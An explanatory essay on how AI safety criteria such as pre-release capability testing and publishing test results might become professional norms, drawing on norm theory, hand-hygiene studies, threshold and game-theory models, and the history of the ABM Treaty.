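# How shared safety criteria and published research become professional norms in AI

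## What is a professional safety norm, and how can one tell that it exists?

A professional safety norm is a precaution that members of a profession take because they expect their colleagues to take it and to think others in the profession should too. Medicine, nuclear power and the chemical industry all have such precautions, and some were ordinary practice before any law required them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a younger field. Companies, universities and governments have proposed many tests of whether an AI system is safe enough, but it is often unclear which of these tests people in the field would be embarrassed to skip.

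Mathai, George and Abraham (2011), in *Efficacy of a multimodal intervention strategy in improving hand hygiene compliance*, observed 1,001 occasions when staff in a 13-bed intensive care unit in northern India needed to clean their hands. Staff did so on 26% of those occasions. Yet of the 105 people who answered a questionnaire, 95% saw a strong link between hand hygiene and preventing infection, and 91% knew that the unit had a protocol. The questionnaire left out nursing students and ward helpers, so the two sets of figures describe slightly different groups. Whether the unit had a norm of hand washing depends on how we define a norm and what we count as evidence of one.

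### Preferring to conform, if others do

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains norms in terms of preferences and expectations. People who follow a norm believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). They prefer to conform when they hold both beliefs and would rather not otherwise.

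The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, states this exactly. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who know that R exists and applies to S, and who prefer to conform to R in S on condition that they believe that

- a large enough part of P conforms to R in S, and
- a large enough part of P expects them to conform. Some people need more than this: they must also believe that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

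The population follows the norm if enough of these people hold those beliefs, rightly or wrongly, and so prefer to conform. So a rule can be a norm in a profession whose members mostly break it, as long as they would follow it if they believed the others did. The 26% in the intensive care unit therefore cannot by itself show whether a norm exists there. Bicchieri does not give a number for "large enough". Each person has a threshold, and their preference to conform depends on whether they believe the group has reached it.

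The prisoner's dilemma shows how a norm can change behavior. Two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3; if neither does, each gets 1; if only one does, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 4. Somebody who cares only about their own payoff will not cooperate, because they get more by refusing whatever the other person does. Safety precautions often create roughly this situation, because whoever takes the precaution spends time on it and much of the benefit goes to other people. A follower of a cooperative norm prefers joint cooperation to getting 4 by refusing, as long as they expect the other player to cooperate and to think that the follower should too. Without that expectation, they go back to trying to get the 4. A norm can therefore collapse even if nobody changes their mind about whether the precaution is worth taking.

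### Norm, criterion, standard, law and habit

People use these words loosely, but one AI precaution, testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, can show the differences. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes this, in crude terms, as the model's performance ceiling. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At least twelve companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known risks.

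A safety criterion is a stated test of whether a system or practice is safe enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes one from version 2.2 of the AI developer Anthropic's policy. Under this criterion, a model needs stronger protections if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone can write such a criterion, and other developers are free to ignore it.

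A safety practice becomes a standard when a recognised body writes it down and adopts it, whether or not the law requires it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an example. Companies that sign it commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

California's Senate Bill 53 is a law that requires large frontier developers, the biggest of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Legal rules are backed by formal sanctions, while social norms are backed by informal ones, and Bicchieri's examples range from gossip to ostracism. A law can also exist without a matching norm. Bicchieri describes a culture in which bribery is illegal and many people sincerely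 condemn it, but nearly everyone tolerates it.

Testing before release is a norm among developers to the extent that the people in charge of a release would hold it back until the evaluation had run, because they believe that other developers do the same and would think badly of them for skipping it. Since the norm depends on what people expect of each other, one cannot tell whether it exists by reading the policy, the Code or the statute.

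A habit needs no such expectations. Bicchieri would brush her teeth whatever her neighbours did. Similarly, an engineer might save a copy of a half-trained model every few hours, whatever other engineers do, because a crash would otherwise destroy the work. A practice can also depend only partly on what others do. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, discusses work by Henderson and Graham, who point out that people wash their hands partly to protect their own health and partly to help protect everyone's. They would do the first anyway, but the second may depend on others doing the same. A developer might similarly test for hacking ability partly because a scandal would lose it customers. That part of the practice would survive if every rival stopped testing, but the rest might not.

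### Four signs of a norm

An outsider can't observe people's expectations directly and has to infer them from visible evidence. From weakest to strongest, the evidence is that members endorse the criterion, that they follow it, that someone notices when a member doesn't, and that the member faces consequences for it.

Scholars who study norms among states have similarly had to separate their measures. *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019), on international criminal law, recommends looking at beliefs, rhetorical support and actions. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), assessments of norm robustness vary widely depending on the concepts behind them, and have often led to competing conclusions.

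Endorsement takes little effort and is easy to overstate. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, warn that people asked about a sensitive practice tend to give the answer they think proper. In one remedy they discuss, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on tails whatever they think, and answers truthfully on heads. Suppose 70 out of 100 engineers say "yes" when asked whether a certain test is a waste of time. About 50 of them said so because of the coin, and the other 20 come from the 50 or so who answered truthfully, so about 40 of the 100 probably think the test is a waste of time. No single "yes" reveals what that engineer thinks. In AI, endorsement mostly takes the form of signed commitments and published policies. *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the evidence from Australia's Department of Industry,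 Science and Resources, notes that companies' implementation of their own frameworks "can be mixed".

Researchers have to observe practice directly, because people's reports of their own behaviour are unreliable. In the Indian unit, 67% of respondents put their own compliance above 50%. *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, a survey of surgical staff in six German hospitals, found self-reported rates above 80% for nearly every type of occasion, while observers on ward rounds recorded rates mostly below 70%. The gap was widest just before aseptic tasks, where physicians overestimated their compliance by about 62 percentage points. Practice is even harder to observe in AI, because developers test their models in private. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private behaviour can persist after people stop following them, because nobody sees how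 many have stopped, and that they may then decay very quickly once this becomes known.

Even an accurate count of how often people follow a practice doesn't show why they follow it. A colleague's objection to an omission is better evidence of a norm, because it shows that the colleague expected the practice to be followed. By this measure, the evidence for a norm of hand washing is weak. Only about a quarter of the respondents in the Indian unit said that colleagues reminded them, and 13% said that they reminded others on at least 40% of the occasions when it was needed. In a study of nursing homes, *Healthcare workers' knowledge, beliefs, and thoughts on improving hand hygiene practices*, several staff said that others skipped hand hygiene, but few wanted to tell them so. Bushuven, Dettenkofer and colleagues (2020), in *Speaking up behavior and cognitive bias in hand hygiene*, surveyed 1,042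 medical students in Germany and Austria, who rated their own readiness to correct others at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4 and said that people corrected their seniors least of all. Only 3.5% of the students who received the survey answered it, and they presumably cared more about hygiene than most, so readiness among all students could well be lower.

Some evidence suggests that pointing out lapses improves compliance. Mathai and colleagues spent eight weeks giving lectures, hanging posters, putting hand rub beside every bed and pointing out lapses as they happened, and hand hygiene compliance rose from 26% to 57%. One cannot tell how much of the rise came from the reminders, and the people who gave them also measured compliance.

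A penalty for violations is the sign of a norm that a profession most often lacks. In the students' written comments, Bushuven and colleagues found four main themes, one of which was that breaking hygiene rules has no consequence. Bicchieri's definition of a norm does not require a penalty. Some people act on what others expect of them without any threat, so a norm can exist without enforcement. But others conform only because somebody might punish them, and if nobody punishes omissions, these people can be expected to lapse when a deadline is close.

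Suppose a profession has 100 members and one safety check. Ninety say that everyone ought to make the check, and 60 make it every time. Thirty work beside someone who would notice if they skipped it, and five would lose something by skipping it, such as a contract or a promotion. A survey would find near-unanimous support for the check, while a newcomer looking for penalties would find that 95 members could skip it and lose nothing. At least 30 of the members who endorse the check do not always make it. At least 30 of those who always make it work where nobody would notice an omission, so something other than a watchful colleague motivates them, perhaps conscience, self-interest, or concern about what colleagues would think if they knew.

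The numbers need not fall in that order. Under a strict inspector, 95 members might be punished for omitting the check while only 20 believe in it. The norm could also exist even if nobody carried out the check. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They never broke their norm of reciprocity, but the trouble they took to avoid situations where it would apply is evidence that they still felt bound by it.

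Members' beliefs about one another also matter. Suppose 60 out of 100 colleagues make a check, and one of them is willing to make it as long as at least half the profession does. If that person believes that only 40 do, they will stop. Bicchieri and colleagues therefore ask respondents separately what they do, what they approve of, how many people out of 100 they think do it, and how many they think approve. A mismatch between people's own views and their guesses about others' views is a sign of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others do not.

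### The groups between which AI safety criteria travel

All these counts depend on which population is counted, and AI has several. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and decide when to release them. Academic machine learning researchers work mainly in universities and publish at large conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and social effects of systems already in use, and have their own conferences, such as FAccT. Outside evaluators such as METR test models or examine developers' policies without selling models of their own. Governments have set up institutes to do similar work, including the UK AI Security Institute, which also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the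 2026 edition of that report lists capability evaluations among the practices of sound risk management. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write agreed practices into documents that buyers and regulators can cite.

These groups overlap, and people move between them, but they are less of a single profession than the phrase "AI safety community" suggests. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The split is large, even though co-authorship is a demanding test, since people can read and respect work by researchers they never write with, and the study sorted papers largely by keyword.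 Harding and Kirk-Giannini also find the split in how people use the word "safety", with safety researchers often treating work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to their field, although it too aims to reduce harm from AI systems.

The split matters for norms because people give some opinions more weight than others. Bicchieri and colleagues use the term "reference network" for the people whose conduct and approval matter to a person. A test that every ethics researcher considers indispensable may not be a norm among the engineers who decide on a release, if those engineers mind only other engineers' disapproval.

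## How does a criterion become something colleagues expect of one another?

A safety criterion usually starts as somebody's opinion about what others should do. Evidence can persuade colleagues that a precaution works without getting them to take it. Most staff in the Indian intensive care unit believed in hand washing but still skipped it most of the time. For a precaution to become a norm, colleagues must also come to expect it of one another. That can happen because they see enough others taking it, they copy someone they respect, someone with power over them insists on it, or they learned it in training before they had an opinion about it.

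### From persuasion to habit

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the spread of norms among governments into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

Norms emerge because someone campaigns for them. The Genevan banker Henry Dunant's experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He wanted armies to treat medical staff and wounded soldiers as neutral. Commanders tended to regard captured medics as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could protect the wounded and still win. Finnemore and Sikkink think facts help at this stage, but that sympathy and moral conviction often matter too. Campaigners also need an organisation to work through, and its staff's training affects which norms it will take up. Economists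 at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs partly because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

A cascade begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Twenty states, about a third of those then existing, gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so even where nobody at home was pressing for it. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the change to other governments and campaigning networks, which praised states that conformed and criticised those that did not. Leaders wanted their country to look legitimate and to belong, and they wanted others to think well of them.

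Which states join also matters. France and Britain produced land mines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban counted for more than the support of a country that had none. The United States refused to back the treaty, but 124 states had backed it by December 1997. The political scientist Margarita Petrova even argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it.

By the last stage, people follow the norm almost automatically and no longer debate it. Professional training is a large part of the reason. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, and armies teach soldiers to sacrifice it for certain strategic goals. In a young field, teachers may have no settled norm to pass on. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed a survey of 3,785 doctoral students in science, engineering and medicine about using AI tools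 in their own research. The largest group, 44%, were fairly comfortable using AI to track and summarise papers but much less comfortable using it to write, analyse data or design experiments. Attitudes did not differ detectably between students in their first two years and those further on, so there is no sign that time in a doctoral programme had changed them. However, the students had chosen to take part, and the survey measured comfort with AI tools rather than safety practice.

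Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why norms reach a tipping point or could predict when one would. Their figure of one third is a pattern in past cases, and many proposed norms never get that far. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned for temperance, which failed to reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink are also writing about governments, which depend on their citizens' consent. An AI company may care just as much about its reputation, but it can lose customers to a less careful rival, a risk that countries did not face when they granted women the vote.

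### Why organisations copy one another

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell identify three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate, as when a government or a large customer insists that a developer have a safety policy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A new developer that does not know how to test whether a model gives help with weapons might borrow an established rival's tests. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Engineers at different companies who took the same courses and read the same papers are likely to bring similar ideas of good practice to work.

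"Normative" has a narrower meaning here than "norm" has for Bicchieri, since any of the three pressures could lead colleagues to expect a practice of one another. The pressures probably differ in how long their effects last. A company that copied a rival's tests because it was unsure what to do may drop them when the rival does, and a company that runs them for a customer may stop when the customer loses interest. Engineers who regard the tests as part of doing the job properly are more likely to object to dropping them. You can't tell which pressure was at work by comparing the companies' policies, because all three could produce the same document.

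DiMaggio and Powell set out to explain why organisations become more alike, so their account is less helpful for explaining why one developer might abandon a practice that the others keep. They did not mean to claim that growing similarity matters more than its opposite, as Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*. Organisations can also adopt the same formal structure but keep it separate from their daily work. Boxenbaum discusses this as decoupling in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*. For example, a developer could have the same testing policy as its rivals on paper but release models much as it did before.

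A simple game can show when a company would gain by adopting a practice, given what it expects its rivals to do. Neither theory covers this question.

### When does publishing pay?

Suppose two AI companies must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to publish their safety test results. The numbers below stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and the public good.

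| A company's payoff | The other publishes | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes | 4 | 0 |
| It withholds | 3 | 2 |

Two companies both do best if both publish their results, perhaps because each can learn from the other's and customers come to trust them both. A company that publishes alone gives critics a list of its faults and no other company's list to compare it with.

Let p be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will publish. Publishing is worth 4 if the other publishes and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Withholding is worth 3 if the other publishes and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Publishing is better when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. A company that thinks the other is as likely to publish as not will withhold, because publishing is worth 2 to it and withholding 2.5. So both companies could prefer that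 everyone publish and still withhold for years because each doubts the other. They need a reason to raise their estimates of p, not further persuasion that publishing is good.

Now suppose that a company earns 5 instead of 3 by withholding while the other publishes, perhaps because customers desert the company whose faults they have read about. If it published too, it would earn only 4. If the other company withholds, withholding earns 2 and publishing earns nothing. Withholding is therefore better however much a company trusts the other to publish. (In the formula, publishing would require 4p > 2 + 3p, so p would have to be above 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1.) The game is now a prisoner's dilemma like the one Bicchieri uses.

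Suppose a company incurs a penalty f whenever it withholds. If the other company publishes, withholding brings 5 − f, so publishing is better when f is above 1. If the other withholds, withholding brings 2 − f, so publishing is better only when f is above 2. When f is between 1 and 2, the company should publish if p, the probability that the other will publish, is above 2 − f. With a penalty of 1.5, it should publish if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. A penalty just above 1 can therefore keep the practice going once both companies have adopted it, but cannot start it while both are withholding. A penalty above 2 makes publishing better whatever the other company does.

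The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract, a sanction imposed by competitors, as in some industries, or a guilty conscience. But managers who treat publishing as a norm in Bicchieri's sense may feel guilty about withholding only when they think the other company is publishing. In that case, guilt can sustain the practice but can't start it. Penalties also deter less when withholding may go undetected. If a company that withholds has only a one in two chance of being penalized, both thresholds double, to 2 and 4. Anyone can see when a company has published nothing, but it is much harder to tell when a company has left out its worst result.

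### Who has to move first?

With more than two companies, the order in which they act starts to matter. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a crowd that may riot, but he means the model to apply to strikes, adopting new technologies and other choices between two options.

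In a group of ten companies, each might have a different threshold, from 0 to 9, for how many others must publish their test results before it does. The company with threshold 0 publishes whatever the others do. That is enough for the company with threshold 1 to publish, those two are enough for the company with threshold 2, and this continues until all ten publish.

If the company whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first company still publishes, but each of the others waits for at least two companies to publish before it, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An outsider would probably conclude that the first group of companies cares about openness and the second does not, although nine of the ten companies have the same threshold in both groups. Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what the group ends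 up doing.

He states the rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are at or below x. The process stops when r(t + 1) equals r(t), because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted. The first group stops at 100% and the second at 10%.

A group of companies that is more willing to publish on average can still publish less than a reluctant group. If all ten companies would publish as soon as one other did, their average threshold would be only 1, yet none would publish, because none would go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, make the same point about a crowd whose members are all eager to act but wait for someone else to throw the first rock. Campaigners should therefore think about which companies they persuade. In the stalled group above, persuading either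 company with a threshold of 2 to publish after just one other has would bring in all the rest. Lowering the most reluctant company's threshold from 9 to 2 would probably take far more persuasion and would change nothing, because that company would also be waiting for a second publisher.

Granovetter does not try to explain where thresholds come from. In the simple version of the model, everyone also has equal influence and nobody who has acted reverses the decision. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI companies. A company might immediately follow one large rival but not five small developers. Some companies may have no threshold at all. In the version of the publishing game where a company gets 5 for being the only one to withhold, it would withhold even if every other company published.

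### What does a public statement add?

So far each company has been able to see or estimate what the others do. Often companies have to decide before they can see anything, and then it matters what they know about each other's knowledge. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, imagines two co-workers separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. Even if both hear the shout, one who cannot tell whether the other heard it will stay on the bus. Glimpsing the other looking up may not be enough, because the other may not know they were seen and may stay on for that reason.

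They lack common knowledge, which would mean that both know about the invitation, both know that the other knows, both know that the other knows this, and so on. People can get common knowledge without reasoning through all these layers. In a meeting, they can see that everyone else is listening, and Chwe thinks this is why some societies have built places of assembly as inward-facing circles.

Private reassurance can fail for the same reason. Suppose an official privately tells each of the two AI companies that the other is willing to publish. The first company knows that the second is willing, but not whether the second has been told the same about the first. If the second has heard nothing, it may put p below 2/3 and withhold, so the first has reason to hesitate. If the official tells them together that both are willing, neither has this worry. A public joint statement does something similar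 for a whole profession, since each signatory can read the other names and knows that the others can read them too.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Even if nobody changed their mind, an engineer who had privately worried about the pace could now see that many colleagues and some managers shared the worry and knew this about one another. But a signature shows what a person supports, and is weaker evidence of what they would do on the day of a release.

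Common knowledge of good intentions is enough only if the companies' doubts are about each other's intentions. In the first publishing game, two companies can both publish once their willingness is common knowledge. In the second, each would withhold even if it were certain that the other wanted everyone to publish. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the companies as in this second position, where none could risk slowing down alone. By September the companies were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That request makes sense if they are right about their position, but a company that would rather not go first could be expected to make it too. The same reluctance affects shared codes for AI safety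 research.

### Do colleagues know what their colleagues think?

People can learn the most from a statement like this one when they have been guessing wrongly about each other. The best evidence that researchers guess wrongly in this way comes from the social sciences. Two precautions against unreliable results spread there during the 2010s: posting a paper's data or computer code online, and pre-registering a study, which means recording its hypotheses or planned analyses in advance.

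For *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) surveyed economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists in 2018 and again in 2020. They sampled authors published in highly cited journals and doctoral students at top-ranked North American universities, and paid most of the published authors at least $75 to answer. Of the 6,114 people they reached, 3,257 (53%) responded. Respondents rated their own opinion of each practice on a five-point scale, then estimated what share of their discipline would choose each point.

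Among respondents, 88% favoured posting data or code and 58% favoured pre-registration. On average, they underestimated how much support their colleagues would express, particularly for pre-registration, and how many colleagues had ever posted data or code. This looks like a mild form of pluralistic ignorance, since people saw less support around them than there was.

Part of the gap may come from the study's design. The respondents were more successful than most of their colleagues, and may have been right that support was lower in the discipline as a whole. The researchers also counted anyone who had *ever* posted data, while respondents estimated how many people in their field *do* post it, which many would take to mean regularly. But overclaiming does not seem to explain much of the gap. When Ferguson and colleagues checked public websites for a sample of the economists and psychologists,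 they found that the self-reports were about 80% accurate.

The practices spread despite the misperception. Among scholars who had their doctorates by 2009, the share who had used at least one open science practice rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% in 2020, by their own recollection of when they started. So pluralistic ignorance may slow a norm's growth but need not stop it. Ferguson and colleagues suggest making the practices easier to see, for example with the badges some journals print on papers with open data.

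An experiment on climate attitudes gives some reason to doubt that correcting the misperception would change what people do. Carbon Brief reports in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* that Kevin Tiede and colleagues gave groups of participants different information about other people's support for climate action or their donations, and saw no obvious effect on how much any group donated. Tiede concluded that telling people how many others support action is probably not enough, but added that people might do more if they had extra time and could choose where to give. Donating also resembles the second publishing game more than the first, since a donor pays the full cost and receives almost none of the benefit. Information about others should matter more where people would act if they expected others to do the same.

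People can also make the opposite error and overestimate how many others share their view. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026), which studies both errors, calls this the false consensus effect. Someone who works among AI safety researchers and hears the same opinions every day might easily make this mistake about the whole field.

For AI, nobody seems to have measured either error. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded both AI researchers' own views on safety practices and their guesses about their peers' views. Existing surveys cover only respondents' own views, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. When another team asked researchers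 to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, only 3% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, although a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. The samples differ, and a person can think a risk deserves concern without ranking it first. Still, a researcher who had read only the first result would have a very different idea of what colleagues believe from one who had read only the second.

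### Can a minority change what everyone does?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a few determined people can overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired group members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did.

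In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the population, an average of 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most ordinary participants switched, and in the group with 31% all of them did. Two of the groups differed by one confederate, and most ordinary participants switched only in the group with the extra one.

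The researchers' model assumes that people remember their last dozen or so partners and choose the name that would have matched most often. Under that assumption, a quarter of the group can be enough to change the name, even though the old one still matches three partners out of four. If 15% of the group always use the new name and everyone else uses the old one, new-name users will be a majority of a participant's partners in only about one in 1,500 sets of 12 rounds. If the share is 25%, it happens in about one in 70. Each person who switches makes the next switch likelier, and if enough people switch early, the group abandons the old name.

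The authors say that 25% is not a universal figure, and there are two reasons not to apply it to AI companies. First, participants saw only their own partner's choice, so a run of unusual partners could mislead them about the group. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so one that sees a quarter of its rivals publish their test results will not mistake them for a majority. Second, a developer in the first publishing game would need to expect more than two thirds of the others to publish before it did the same, while a participant choosing between names needs to expect only half to choose a name.

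The new name was also as good as the old one and took no extra effort to use once others used it. A safety test takes staff and computing time, and it may delay a release, even when every rival runs it too. Centola and colleagues' model predicts that a somewhat larger minority could still succeed if people were biased towards the old convention, but it still assumes that people are rewarded for matching. Without that reward, as in the publishing game where a player who withholds alone gets 5, the committed minority would go on publishing while everyone else had a reason not to.

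Other experiments have come closer to norms that people have reasons to leave. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed participants' preferences, so that participants had to weigh the benefit of leaving an old norm against the drawback of standing out. They used a laboratory because field data could not show which models predict tipping. Their VoxEU article, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, explains that it is hard to know whether people still support a norm they follow. The same difficulty applies to a profession where nobody runs a certain safety test. Its members may think the test is worthless, or most of them may be waiting for someone else to start.

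## How do safety ideas cross from one community to another?

In the experiment with faces and names, everyone belonged to one group and could respond to what the others did, but a safety test for AI often has to pass between groups that read different papers and want different things. An academic may invent the test, an official may ask for it, and an engineer at a company may have to run it. Experts can carry an idea between groups by advising decision-makers or taking jobs among them. An idea can also spread through a document or test that each group finds useful for its own reasons.

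### How experts come to influence decisions

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) explains how experts carry ideas between communities in person. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, tests for deciding which claims are sound, and a policy project, which they presumably pursue because they think it would make people better off. A general faith in science is not enough to unite them, since people who have it can still interpret the same data differently.

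A community of specialists begins to influence policy when officials are uncertain where their country's interest lies. When governments first heard that the ozone layer might be under threat, for example, they could not work out their interests from political rules of thumb. They needed somebody to explain the process and the likely results of acting or not acting. Officials in this position consult specialists, often after a crisis has shown them how little they understand. The specialists may tell them where the country's interest lies, or explain the problem so that officials can work it out themselves. If members of the community then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can become part of the routine there and outlast the crisis.

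Haas does not think experts usually get their way. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics has tended to decide the matter. Some contributors to the special issue assumed that leaders defer only to advice that helps them do what they already want. In his article on economic planning after the Second World War, G. John Ikenberry found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

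In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) writes that most later research has looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. A single case can show how an idea reached a government, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens, because researchers seldom write case studies of advice that everyone ignored.

### How a theory of missile defence reached Moscow

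In an article in the same issue, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that an American epistemic community worked out a theory of how to make nuclear war less likely, that the theory spread to the Soviet Union, and that the two countries built it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

The theory ran against common sense, because it treated defending one's own cities as dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and each believes it can deter the other as long as 100 of its missiles would get through. If one builds a defence that stops 95% of incoming missiles, only 50 of the other's would get through, so the other needs 2,000 to restore its deterrent. The defended country might also be tempted to strike first. If it destroyed 900 of the other's missiles on the ground, its defence would face only the remaining 100, and about five would get through. The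 other country can foresee this, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. If both agree to leave their cities undefended, neither needs more missiles to overcome a defence, and neither gains as much by striking first.

Nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied on theories and models like this one. Strategists, economists and physicists at places such as the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT developed it in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration.

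The argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race reached Soviet scientists partly through the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings of scientists from East and West that began in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada. The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made the argument at the 1964 meeting in Udaipur, India, but Soviet participants were sceptical. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. American and Soviet scientists kept discussing it, at Pugwash and in a smaller joint study group. By the time formal talks began in 1969, the Soviet side wanted limits on defences. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each.

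### Would the two governments have agreed anyway?

Both governments also had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked. Soviet leaders could expect to lose a race in a technology where the Americans were ahead, and the US Senate had nearly blocked the American system in 1969. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. Supporters who wanted advantage did not have to believe the strategists' theory.

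The timing fits both explanations. Soviet policy changed after scientists had argued about missile defence for several years and after the United States announced, in September 1967, that it would build a limited defence of its own.

The terms that Soviet negotiators sought are more informative. Fear of falling behind could explain why Moscow wanted some agreement, but it less easily explains why Moscow was keen on one that left nearly all its own cities undefended. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of unofficial diplomacy, links the scientists' influence to this preference. In the case study's discussion thread, its author explains that if the meetings had any effect, they made Soviet negotiators willing to propose extensive limits. The author doubts that the meetings were necessary for the treaty itself, since ordinary bargaining might have produced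 the same result, and thinks that Pugwash had little or no influence on the agreement about offensive missiles that came out of the same talks.

Haas's contributors tried to separate experts' influence from politics by comparing a government's beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Only the first comparison is possible here, because scientists from both superpowers took part and there was no third superpower to compare them with. Records of who persuaded whom would help most. *Unarmed Forces*, a review in Physics Today, says the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book on these contacts makes a "powerful argument" that they swayed even governments inclined to dismiss scientists as amateurs. But Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) points out that Pugwash is hard to research because the meetings were private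 and the organisation was complicated. Kubbig (1998), working from sources that nobody had evaluated systematically, found that Pugwash mattered as a place to talk but had clear limits.

Scholars have had a similar argument about the end of the Cold War. Risse-Kappen argues in *Ideas do not float freely* that theories based on power and interests cannot explain the specific content of the change in Soviet policy. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) object that scholars had built dozens of complex models of the influence of ideas but only a few bare accounts of the Soviet Union's material incentives. Their objection also matters for the ABM Treaty, where ideas may look more important than they were if more people have looked for their influence. On the evidence so far, the scientists probably did more to shape what Moscow proposed than to decide whether there would be a treaty.

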